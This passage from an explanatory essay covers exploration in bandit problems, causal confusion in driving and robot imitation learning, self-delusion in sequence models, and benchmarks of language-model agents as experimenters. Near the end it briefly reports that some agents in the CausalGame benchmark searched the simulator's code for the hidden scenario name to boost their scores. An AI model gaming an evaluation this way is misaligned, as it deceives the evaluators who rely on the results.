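where t is the number of the round and n is how often the agent has pulled the lever. Suppose the first pull of U fails. In round 2 its rating is 0 + √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, which is more than the 0.5 of S, so the agent tries U again. If U's rating later falls below 0.5, the agent switches to S. But n then stays the same while ln t keeps growing, so U's rating climbs back above 0.5 and the agent returns to it. It can't abandon U for good.

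Continuing to test the uncertain lever loses reward when that lever really is worse. If U paid with probability 0.4, the agent would pull it roughly 200 ln t times in t rounds, or about 2,800 times in a million rounds, and lose about 280 units of reward in total. An agent that wrongly settles on S when U pays with probability 0.7 loses 200,000 units over the same period.

The bonus has to keep growing with the number of rounds. If an agent instead uses a bonus of 1/√n, which doesn't depend on the round, it rates U at 0.45 after five failures in a row and abandons it. The chance of this is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that any fixed level of optimism leaves some probability of permanent failure. That probability falls exponentially as the level rises, but the expected loss still grows in proportion to the number of rounds,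 whereas with UCB1 it grows only with the logarithm of that number. They also find that if many agents share one record of results, a small fraction of strong optimists does most of the exploration the group needs, because everyone learns from their trials.

Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. In each round, the agent draws a value for U at random from its current beliefs and pulls U if the value is above 0.5. The probability that it pulls U therefore equals the probability it assigns to U being better. After one failure, that probability is 25%, so it tries U again after four rounds on average. After four failures and no successes, it is 1/32. The probability stays the same until the agent next pulls U, so the agent will eventually pull it. The drawback is a longer wait after bad luck, since ten failures in a row reduce the probability to 1/2,048. Thompson sampling also helps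 against dogmatic priors, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. An agent that is 91% sure of hell would draw some other environment about one time in eleven, and might then try U.

Forced exploration makes the agent sometimes act regardless of its beliefs. In the ε-greedy method, the agent picks a lever at random with a small probability, say 0.1, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. An agent that has wrongly switched to S therefore still pulls U in about one round in twenty. If U's failures exceed its successes by one, the successes take 2.5 more pulls on average to catch up, or about fifty rounds. But the agent also keeps pulling S in one round in twenty after it has learned that U is better. This lowers its reward by an average of 0.01 a round for ever, or 10,000 over a million rounds. To avoid this, an agent can experiment less often over time, as Herbert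 Robbins proposed in 1952 with a fixed schedule.

An agent that chooses a price or a dose needs to vary what it tries enough. In Den Boer and Zwart's method, the seller avoids prices too close to the average of its past prices, and the excluded range slowly narrows. The seller then learns the best price, and the total expected loss after T periods grows only slightly faster than √T. Keskin and Zeevi fix the problem without forced experiments, by limiting how much past data the estimate uses. In the lever example, an agent that forgot its early failures would return to the uniform prior, find the levers equal and pull U again. However, it may also forget good data.

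### When trying is too dangerous

In all these calculations, a bad pull loses only one round's payoff. Suppose instead that each pull of U has a 1% chance of breaking the machine, after which neither lever pays again. An agent that always pulls U earns about 70 on average before the machine breaks, while one that always pulls S earns 500 in 1,000 rounds. An optimistic agent that doesn't know about the risk would discover it only when the machine broke, too late to use what it had learned. Thompson sampling and forced exploration have the same problem.

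The dogmatic agent would do well here. Its belief that deviating leads to disaster is true in some worlds and false in others, and it can't safely learn from its own experience which kind it is in. It has to get the evidence elsewhere, such as from a simulator, records of other agents' attempts, someone who knows the machine, or a trial on a cheap copy. Each source has its own errors, but none requires the agent to risk its only machine.

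In other cases, the learner can explore, but someone else bears the risk. Keskin and Zeevi mention a physician who is learning how the dose of a drug affects patients. A forced experiment gives the current patient a dose that the physician thinks is worse, to benefit later patients. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study a long line of users who see all earlier results but care only about their own. Each user makes several choices in a row, for example when trying different prompts on an AI system, and so has a reason to explore a little. With any fixed number of choices per user and even a tiny penalty per trial, there is still a positive probability that the users abandon the better of two options after a limited number of tries. This remains true if a user cares only about the worst outcome in the series, like a driver who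 wants to avoid a crash. So someone still has to organise the exploration and decide who bears its risks.

### Do language models explore?

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play bandit games, using several prompt designs that included the rules and the results so far. In the main game, the best of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. They called a run a suffix failure if the model never chose the best arm in the second half. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of ten 100-round runs. Among standard algorithms, the rate was 48% for one that never explores, 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling.

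The problem did not show in GPT-4's median reward over those 100 rounds, which was higher than UCB's because GPT-4 found the best arm early in the other runs and stayed with it. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60% of runs and earned much less than UCB. With some other prompts, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way: it kept choosing all the arms about equally often and never used the results it had seen.

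Only one combination worked. Its prompt hinted that GPT-4 should explore and asked it to reason step by step, and separate software computed the average payoff of each arm. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, 3% were suffix failures, compared with 12% when GPT-4 got the raw history. Averages are easy to compute for five arms, but it is less clear what such a summary should contain in a complicated environment.

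These failures could come from poor estimates or from poor choices. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of poor choices in Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models. With ten arms and fifty rounds, the two larger versions tried only 65% of the arms on average, and added few new ones after the tenth round. Schmied and colleagues then told the largest version to calculate the UCB ratings and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. Even then, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. Its failures therefore came mostly from its choices, and better estimates alone would not have fixed them.

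The simplest and most effective fix was to force the model to try every arm once at the start, which brought the largest version close to UCB's performance. Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards also made the smallest version try more arms, and an extra reward for trying new arms during training raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

The problem still appears in newer tests. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-and-exploit programs outperformed language models on all of its interactive search tasks, at every limit on the number of attempts. In one task, which was to find the highest point of an unknown function, the models often settled on a local peak early and used most of their remaining attempts close to it.

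*Semantic Bandits* (2026) examines where the early preference comes from by giving the options names that suggest which one is good. The suggestion is correct in one condition and misleading in the other. The table shows averages after nine turns of a three-option game, with regret scaled so that 0 is best.

| Model | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Options tried, helpful names | Options tried, misleading names |
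|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Qwen and OLMo did almost perfectly with helpful names, although they hardly explored. They behaved nearly the same way with misleading names, which led to large losses. Gemini usually tried all three options, which made its results slightly worse when the names were helpful and much better when they weren't. With five options and misleading names, it tried fewer than three on average and its regret rose to 0.60. All three are small or inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But they show that a test with sensibly named options can make a model that barely explores look like an excellent learner.

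## Driving policies that mistake an effect for a cause

An agent that can't explore safely can use imitation learning, in which it learns from a record of what an expert, such as a human driver, saw and did. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a neural network to predict the expert's action from the observation. The network then drives by taking the predicted action. This method needs no reward and no dangerous trials, but the record doesn't show which parts of the observation made the expert act.

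*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained to imitate the driver from images of the road and the dashboard, and another is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well. When they drive, the network trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only when the brake light is on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

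Suppose the recording has ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for five seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after braking, when the light is still on. That is 2 frames in 600, so the rule is right 99.7% of the time. A rule based on pedestrians depends on recognising them in the image, so it could easily make more mistakes. Testing both rules on other recordings of the same driver wouldn't expose the false one, because the light and the braking nearly always coincide there too.

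Intervening on the light would show that it doesn't cause the driver to brake. In the recorded data, the driver brakes in 98% of the frames where the light is on. If someone wired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake in only about 8% of frames, as before.

When the network drives, the light depends on the network's own last action. If the network isn't braking, the light is off, so it doesn't brake and the light stays off. If something made it brake, the light would come on and keep it braking. The two frames in 600 that the rule gets wrong are the only ones where the driver starts or stops braking, and the network can't do either. A collision doesn't correct the rule, because a cloned network normally stops learning before it starts to drive.

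### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested for this error in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. One received the ordinary observations, and the other also received the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in demonstrations they hadn't trained on.

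As the number of demonstrations grew, the network given only ordinary observations approached the expert's score. The network given the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

The researchers planted this input deliberately, so the experiment shows that the error can happen but not how common it is. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Wang and co-authors obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the extra input was natural. Both of Wang's networks received an overhead view of the car, and one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove about half as far as the other network and had an average of 6.5 collisions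 against 3.4, although collision counts varied a lot.

### Cars that stay stopped

A car's speed can mislead a network in the same way as the brake light. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the driving simulator CARLA to copy a program that drove well because it had full access to the simulation. The networks received one camera image and the car's current speed. In the demonstrations, a car that was stopped, for example at a red light, was almost always still stopped in the next frame. The networks learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating, and some cars that stopped never started again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

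Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of test drives that ended with a car stuck in this way rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours drove best. The researchers explain that extra hours of ordinary driving mostly repeat common situations, so the variety of the data grows too slowly.

One remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which requires it to pick up visual clues such as a clear road or the colour of a traffic light. In a town and weather that were new to the network, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that training a network explicitly to predict when to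 stop and go removes most of the remaining failures, though some persist at traffic lights. It explains that stuck cars escape when other vehicles move, because this changes the image and can change the network's output. On an empty street, the image doesn't change while the car is stopped.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general version, the copycat problem. When a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, the rule "repeat the previous action" is right at every step except the one where the driver sets off. A network given two successive frames can infer the previous action from them, so it can learn this rule even if the frames show no brake light or speedometer.

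To test this, they trained clones, networks that imitate an expert, to control six simulated robots from the last two frames of joint positions. They measured how well a robot's last nine actions predicted its next one. For every robot, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The error in predicting the clone's actions was 30% of the error for the expert's with a running cheetah, and less than 3% with a humanoid. The clones whose actions were most predictable compared with the expert's also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward, and some cheetahs never started to move.

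Removing the earlier frame makes copying impossible, but it also takes away information the network needs. Joint positions in a single frame don't show how fast the joints are moving, and networks that saw only the latest frame did worse on five of the six robots.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the harmful part. They trained a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal representation, and trained the first to prevent this. They also gave the second network the correct next action, so that training did not push the first to discard information that the two actions share. The average reward rose from 592 to 1,296 for a walking robot (the expert scored 2,428) and from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper (the expert scored 1,780). For the humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671 (the expert scored 4,963). The method assumes that the previous action is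 what misleads the network, and it did not significantly improve performance when the input was images.

One of their comparisons shows that prediction accuracy can be a badly misleading way to choose between two policies. In Hopper, a simpler version of the remedy made more than ten times the plain clone's error when predicting the expert's actions, but earned more than twice as much reward.

### An agent that treats its own actions as evidence

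An agent that copies an expert can fail even if it predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item of a sequence from the earlier ones. Such a model can act by generating the expert's next action and then continuing from there.

Their smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, but the record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

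P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is therefore certain that the expert will find the prize, and it is right.

Now the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of ½ and picks box 1 at random. If it adds this choice to the sequence as though the expert had made it, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. Picking box 2 would have produced the same probability for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The prize's location is a confounder because it determines both the choice and the outcome in the record.

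The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention. The expert's rule for choosing a box no longer applies, so the choice says nothing about the prize:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½.

The model should therefore assign the prize a probability of ½. It can learn from what is in the box, but not from the fact that it opened the box.

The delusion may persist even after a few bad results. In a second example there are five arms. The best gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This result should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, by three. But if the model mistakes its own pull for the expert's, it first multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1, or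 six, so the failed pull ends up doubling them.

In one run of 20 rounds that Ortega and colleagues report, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was the best and arm 3 produced a reward only five times. The results alone favour arm 1 over arm 3 by almost 20,000 to 1. When the model also counts its own pulls as evidence, the odds favour arm 3 by about 31 billion to 1. Unlike the lever agent, which stopped collecting the data it needed when it gave up on the better lever, this model gets relevant data in nearly every round, but the evidence it draws from its own behaviour outweighs them. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three reported runs. In three other runs, where it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

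The same can happen in conversation, because a language model's earlier words become part of the text it continues. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a customer corrects it, it agrees, but it repeats the guess when the customer asks again. Self-delusion may also be part of why language-model agents repeat failed actions. Self-delusion matters little when the observations soon reveal what the expert knew, as they often do.

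Training with corrective feedback can prevent this error. The model plays many games, and after each of its choices, an expert who can see the prize reveals which box was right. The model's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice, but the game continues from the model's own choice. In games where the model itself opened box 1, the prize is there only half the time, so the model learns to expect it there with probability ½. Ortega and colleagues show that with enough such training, the model's predictions match those of an agent that treats its past actions as interventions.

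Recordings can't replace this expert. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't include what would have happened next. Switching to a recorded game in which the expert did open box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 in every such game. Using a larger model or more recordings doesn't solve this problem.

### Expert corrections and trial runs

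Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a similar form of training in 2011 with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains with these examples added. In the brake-light case, the network would approach a pedestrian while the brake light was off, and the expert would label the frame "brake". After enough of these labels, the light would no longer predict the right action. DAgger was designed for a different problem, in which a learner's small mistakes take it to situations missing from the demonstrations.

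Asking an expert for labels works well with enough labels. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the walking robot scored 701 with 100 expert labels and 2,170 with 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. But de Haan and colleagues needed hundreds of labels for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. The expert must also be available, and the learner may have to get into dangerous situations before anyone can label them.

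De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to check whether a statistical test could find the true causes from the demonstrations alone. Every input, including the previous action, which was not a cause, carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action. Once they controlled for the previous observation and action, every input carried less than 0.03 bits, so a standard test would conclude that none of them was a cause. The car's present position and speed follow exactly from its previous state and the previous action, so they add no information once those are known.

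Their own method therefore uses experiments. Each of n inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. During training, the researchers hide a random subset of the inputs from the network and mark which ones are missing, so that the same network can later act according to any candidate graph. In the brake-light case, one graph would include the light and the pedestrian as causes, and another only the pedestrian. To choose between graphs, the researchers either run the network on the task with different graphs and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the graphs lead to the most different actions.

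Hopper has 14 inputs in this set-up, so there are 16,384 candidate sets of causes. The method doesn't try them all, because it assumes each input adds to or subtracts from the score separately. It found the true causes after tens of trial runs. GAIL, which trains a learner until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well. Asking the expert also worked for Hopper and MountainCar, with far fewer questions than DAgger, but not for the Atari games.

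The method assumes that each input measures one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each mixed several quantities, the method's score fell from −137 to −145 when it used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it questioned an expert. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to describe each image with 30 or 50 numbers. This worked in Pong, where the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol for the previous action. But when Wen and colleagues tested the method on their robots, it scored lower than plain cloning on all four robots it could run on. They suspect that it failed to separate the inputs.

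### Assumptions in place of an expert

More recent methods need neither an expert to consult nor a reward, though some rely on a supplied causal diagram. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), an ant-like robot learns to cross a maze. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot, so the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass turns into walls.

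A graphical rule determines from the diagram which inputs a policy can safely use. It excludes the compass in the first set of mazes and a vibration sensor in the second, where a humanoid robot walks through earth tremors. The table shows how often the robots reached the goal under changed conditions. The new methods also learn from practice runs, which helps in long tasks because a cloned policy drifts off course.

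| Maze | Expert | Cloning with all inputs | Cloning with safe inputs | Better of the two new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 88% | 0% | 78% | 91% |
| Ant, large | 56% | 0% | 40% | 59% |
| Humanoid, medium | 34% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Humanoid, large | 7% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

The ant results are dramatic, while in the largest humanoid maze even the expert usually failed and the differences mean little. Under the training conditions, the policies with and without the misleading input earned similar rewards, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault. But Tagor and colleagues built the mazes and knew the diagram. Their results show how much a correct diagram is worth to a learner, not how to obtain one. The method also assumes that hidden influences last only a limited number of steps and that the causal structure stays the same throughout. (Hidden common causes also mislead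 agents that learn from reward.)

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, instead use the timing of the hidden influence. In their example, airline staff set profit margins, and operating costs unknown to the staff are then added to the ticket price. These costs affect both the recorded prices and the market conditions that the learner sees, so plain cloning confuses the effect of the costs with the staff's policy. If each cost disturbance fades within k steps, events from more than k steps ago still influence present conditions but are unrelated to the present disturbance. These earlier events can therefore help predict today's price only through the staff's decisions, which makes them what statisticians call an instrument.

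In a simulation of this example, plain cloning did little better than acting at random. The new method came closest to the expert, and it also did best on three simulated robots. However, it requires that the disturbance is simply added to the expert's action, and that someone knows k or an upper limit for it, which the data generally can't confirm. Its advantage also shrinks as k grows. With k at 20 in the ticket example, it did about as well as an older method that doesn't account for what the staff know about seasonal demand.

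In other cases, the learner has noisy measurements of what the expert knew. For instance, a driver brakes according to how slippery the road is, but the learner sees only a wheel-slip sensor that may behave differently in another car. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) uses the sensor during training to work out how the driver would act if the car's speed and distance were set to given values, do(S = s). The policy then takes the action the driver would choose most often across all road conditions, and doesn't use the sensor when it drives.

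On partly simulated hospital data, this policy performed better than cloning when conditions changed. It assumes that the expert's way of deciding stays the same, and that the sensor reading depends on the hidden condition and not on the rest of the recorded state. The drawback is that a policy that ignores every sign of ice can't brake earlier on an icy road.

The teacher can also tell the learner what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot arm learning to pick up a coffee cup. If a bowl stands next to the cup in every demonstration, the robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl, and fail when someone takes the bowl away. In the paper's method, people put physical markers on the relevant objects and describe what they are doing, for example "pick up the cup". The robot uses the markers and descriptions to filter its camera images during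 training, and needs no markers afterwards. It succeeded more often than robots that had to find the relevant features themselves, especially in new situations, and people spent less time teaching it. But the teacher has to know which features matter, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily put every visual cue they rely on into words.

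## A hidden common cause that more data does not remove

An agent that learns from its own trials chooses its actions itself, so it can measure what they cause. This gives it an advantage over one that learns from recordings, such as the network that braked only when the brake light was on. But even correct measurements can lead the agent to a poor policy if something it can't see influences both the payoffs and what someone was about to do.

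Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines. Which machine a gambler is inclined to play depends entirely on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The gamblers don't know that these conditions influence them, but the casino does. Its machines detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts to exploit the gamblers' habits.

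| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four rows are equally likely, so gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability

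(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15.

If a coin decides, machine 1 pays with probability

(0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30,

and machine 2 has the same average. Gamblers who always play the machine they were not inclined to play win with probability

(0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45.

In the story, the law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors recruit gamblers, send each to a random machine and find a rate of exactly 30%, so the casino passes, even though its ordinary customers win half as often.

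### Accurate answers to the wrong question

Suppose a learning program tells each gambler which machine to play, without data on which machine the gambler is inclined to choose. Its choices are unrelated to drunkenness and the lights, so its estimates for both machines approach 0.30, the correct value of both P(win | do(machine 1)) and P(win | do(machine 2)). Since these values are equal, gamblers win with probability 0.30 however the program divides them between the machines.

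The best policy earns 0.45 per round, 0.15 more than the program, which adds up to a shortfall of 150 over 1,000 rounds. In simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, standard Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150.5. More exploration wouldn't help, because the program already tries both machines about equally often.

The program needs to know how often machine 1 would pay a gambler who was about to play machine 2. It has learned only that the machine pays at a rate of 0.30 when gamblers play it regardless of inclination. That rate is the average of 0.15 for gamblers inclined towards machine 1 and 0.45 for the others.

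A gambler's inclination is therefore useful evidence, even though it doesn't reveal whether the gambler is drunk or whether the lights are blinking. A gambler inclined towards machine 1 may be sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, but machine 2 is better in both cases. A program that asks for the inclination and recommends the other machine does as well as one that observes both conditions.

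It could even work this out without trying it. Half the gamblers are inclined towards machine 1 and win there with probability 0.15. If q is the probability that the other half would win on machine 1, the inspectors' result implies

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

so q is 0.45. This takes both the inspectors' experiment and the records of ordinary play. With three machines, the same equation would have two unknowns, and the program would generally have to experiment separately with gamblers of each inclination.

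Bareinboim and colleagues changed Thompson sampling to keep separate results for each inclination, which reduced its regret over 1,000 rounds to 11.0. A version that also started with the records of ordinary play, which show what following the inclination earns, had a regret of 0.9.

In their other example, ordinary players win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but in a randomised trial, players win 35% of the time on machine 1 and 37.5% on machine 2. A program that trusted the records of ordinary play would send everyone to machine 1, and one that experimented would send everyone to machine 2. Players would win 45% of the time if each instead used the machine they were not inclined to choose.

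Going against an inclination doesn't always help. If the casino swapped the payouts of its machines, gamblers would do better following their inclinations. A program that computes its choices entirely from recorded inputs has no such inclination, because nothing hidden influences its choices. But many agents act on a person's request or another system's output, which can depend on things the agent doesn't record.

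### What the casino's records leave open

An agent that has only the records of ordinary play sees both machines pay 15% of the time. A different casino, whose machines pay 15% of the time to everyone, would produce the same records. Going against the inclination pays off 45% of the time in the original casino and 15% in the other, and the agent cannot work out which casino it is in from these records, however many it has.

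An effect is identifiable if the agent's causal assumptions and unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. One common way to establish this is the back-door criterion. In the casino, drunkenness and the lights influence both the machine played and the payout. This creates a back-door path, a connection between action and outcome that runs through the causes of the action. A set of recorded variables meets the criterion if it blocks every such path and contains no effects of the action. The agent can then use

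P(win | do(machine 1)) = Σ P(win | machine 1, z) P(z),

where z runs over the combinations of values of the recorded variables.

Drunkenness and the lights together meet the criterion, but recording them would not be enough. In each of the four situations, gamblers always play one particular machine, so the records, like the server agent's, would contain no results for the other machine. If enough gamblers departed from these habits, the formula would give the correct value of 0.30.

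### World models of modular agents

Hidden causes can mislead a language-model agent's world model in the same way. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai) studies agents that use several modules, such as a shop assistant with separate services for payments and shipping. Suppose an unlogged stock check triggers both a payment update and a shipment. A model trained on the logs learns that shipments follow payment updates. If the agent then updates a payment itself, the model wrongly predicts a shipment.

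Song and Cai prove that when the agent intervenes, even the best predictor fitted to such logs has a higher mean squared error than a correct causal model. The gap equals the average squared difference between their predictions. In the casino, a predictor fitted to ordinary play gives machine 1 a 0.15 probability of paying out, but the true probability under intervention is 0.30. The extra error is (0.30 − 0.15)², or 0.0225, however many records the predictor is fitted to. When one module's output feeds into another, the error can grow, shrink or cancel out.

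In simulations without a hidden common cause, the predictor fitted to sequences had an error of 0.043, close to the causal model's 0.040. With the strongest hidden influence, its error rose to 16.3 while the causal model's stayed at 0.040. But the researchers gave the causal model the true graph, which an agent would first have to find.

CausalCompose tries to find causal links between modules by checking whether changes in one module repeatedly follow actions in another, with a consistent direction and delay. If each trial has at least a 10% chance of revealing a true link, the probability of missing that link after 50 trials is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. This bound doesn't limit the chance of finding a false link. The method also treats the agent's own actions as interventions, which is wrong if a hidden factor influences them. Choosing some actions at random would avoid that problem.

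Song and Cai tested the method on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and on household tasks in a text-based world. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Task | No world model | Model fitted to sequences | True causal graph supplied | CausalCompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 38% | 33% | 52% | 55% |
| Airline | 18% | 33% | 24% | 39% |
| Household | 42% | 37% | 43% | 50% |

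CausalCompose did better than an agent with the true causal graph, so its advantage can't come only from knowing the causal structure. It also checks whether an action's prerequisites are in place, has the agent revise actions whose predicted effects conflict, and compares each result with what it predicted. In a separate test on the customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of the agent with the true graph from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. Song and Cai conclude that causal models help when an agent can identify the dependencies and use them when deciding what to do. Their benchmark results better support the claim about using dependencies than the claim about identifying them, because the tasks don't isolate the effect of a hidden common cause.

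### Language-model agents as experimenters

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents can discover for themselves that their records are misleading. In it, 30 language models designed drones that must survive dangerous missions. The agent sets the strength of components such as the engine, wings and antenna. In most scenarios it starts with records of earlier flights, and it can then test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches. Finally, it submits a report explaining its choice and a single design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones. Each model played each of the 14 scenarios three times.

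Six scenarios contain an antenna trap. A working antenna emits signals that help enemies find the drone, adding 0.75 to the probability of detection when the antenna is at full health. Storms destroy weakly protected antennas, which makes the drones harder to detect. The surviving drones therefore tend to have damaged antennas, and an agent that sees mainly survivors may conclude that antennas need more protection. This error is due to selection bias, in which some outcomes are more likely than others to be included in the data. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected, and about 82% of drones with this design survive.

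Seven other scenarios have a hidden common cause. The zone where a drone flies determines both its altitude, which the agent can see, and the level of electromagnetic interference, which it can't. The interference causes drone losses, but low-flying drones are lost more often, so the agent may improve the engine to make them fly higher. The remedy is a shield together with a signal filter. A shield of strength 25 removes 37.5% of the interference, the filter removes 55%, and the two together remove 92.5%. At an interference level of 0.8, the simulator's formula gives a failure probability of 1 with neither, 0.60 with the shield alone, 0.39 with the filter alone and 0 with both.

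The agent sets the shield and the filter itself, so it can measure their effects without observing the interference. The hidden cause makes the flight records misleading but doesn't prevent a good experiment. The drone designer is therefore better off than the casino's learning program, whose experiments leave out the inclination it needs.

The remaining scenario adds measurement error to the weather readings, especially in storms, and storms become less common between the test flights and the final evaluation. One of the interference scenarios also changes conditions before the final evaluation. The table gives average survival rates in the final evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest overall.

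| Scenarios | Needed to win | Claude Opus 4.5 | All 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna (six) | 75% | 79% | 72% |
| Interference (six) | 75% | 70% | 63% |
| Interference, with changed conditions | 75% | 31% | 33% |
| Noisy weather, with changed conditions | 55% | 27% | 25% |

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 68.0% over all 14 scenarios. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%, and Chen and colleagues put the best achievable rates at 78% to 85%. Much of Claude's gap to the best achievable rates comes from the two scenarios where conditions change, and without them its average is 74.4%. Even perfect experiments under the earlier conditions would not reveal the coming change, so those two scores are weak evidence of poor causal reasoning. The interference results are stronger evidence, because the agents could have found the remedy by testing.

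When the researchers replaced the biased records with balanced ones, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting, 67.8% at a high setting and 65.4% at the highest. Some agents also abandoned good designs. In one antenna run, 70% of Claude Opus 4.5's drones survived with an antenna strength of 5, but it then submitted a design with a strength of 10. Noise may explain some of these reversals. With 20 drones in a batch, chance alone moves the survival rate by about 10 percentage points, so one batch can't reliably separate a good design from a slightly better one.

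The reports suggest that many good designs came from trial and error. The language models that graded the sessions gave only 5–7% of them any credit for causal reasoning. These judges agreed only moderately on this part, but survival rates support their grades. Among agents whose test drones survived 75–85% of the time, those that explained the mechanism did 3.0 points better in the final evaluation than in testing, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

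Some agents with command-line access searched the simulator's software for the answer. When they found the scenario's hidden name, survival rose by 18.5 points on average. Chen and colleagues then removed the leak, and the scores in the table come from the corrected version.

Even when the hidden cause is recorded, an agent may ignore good data because it trusts a name. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave older models data about a drink's effect on health and changed only the drink's brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data implied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial in all four cases and was right in two.

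### When the data cannot determine the effect

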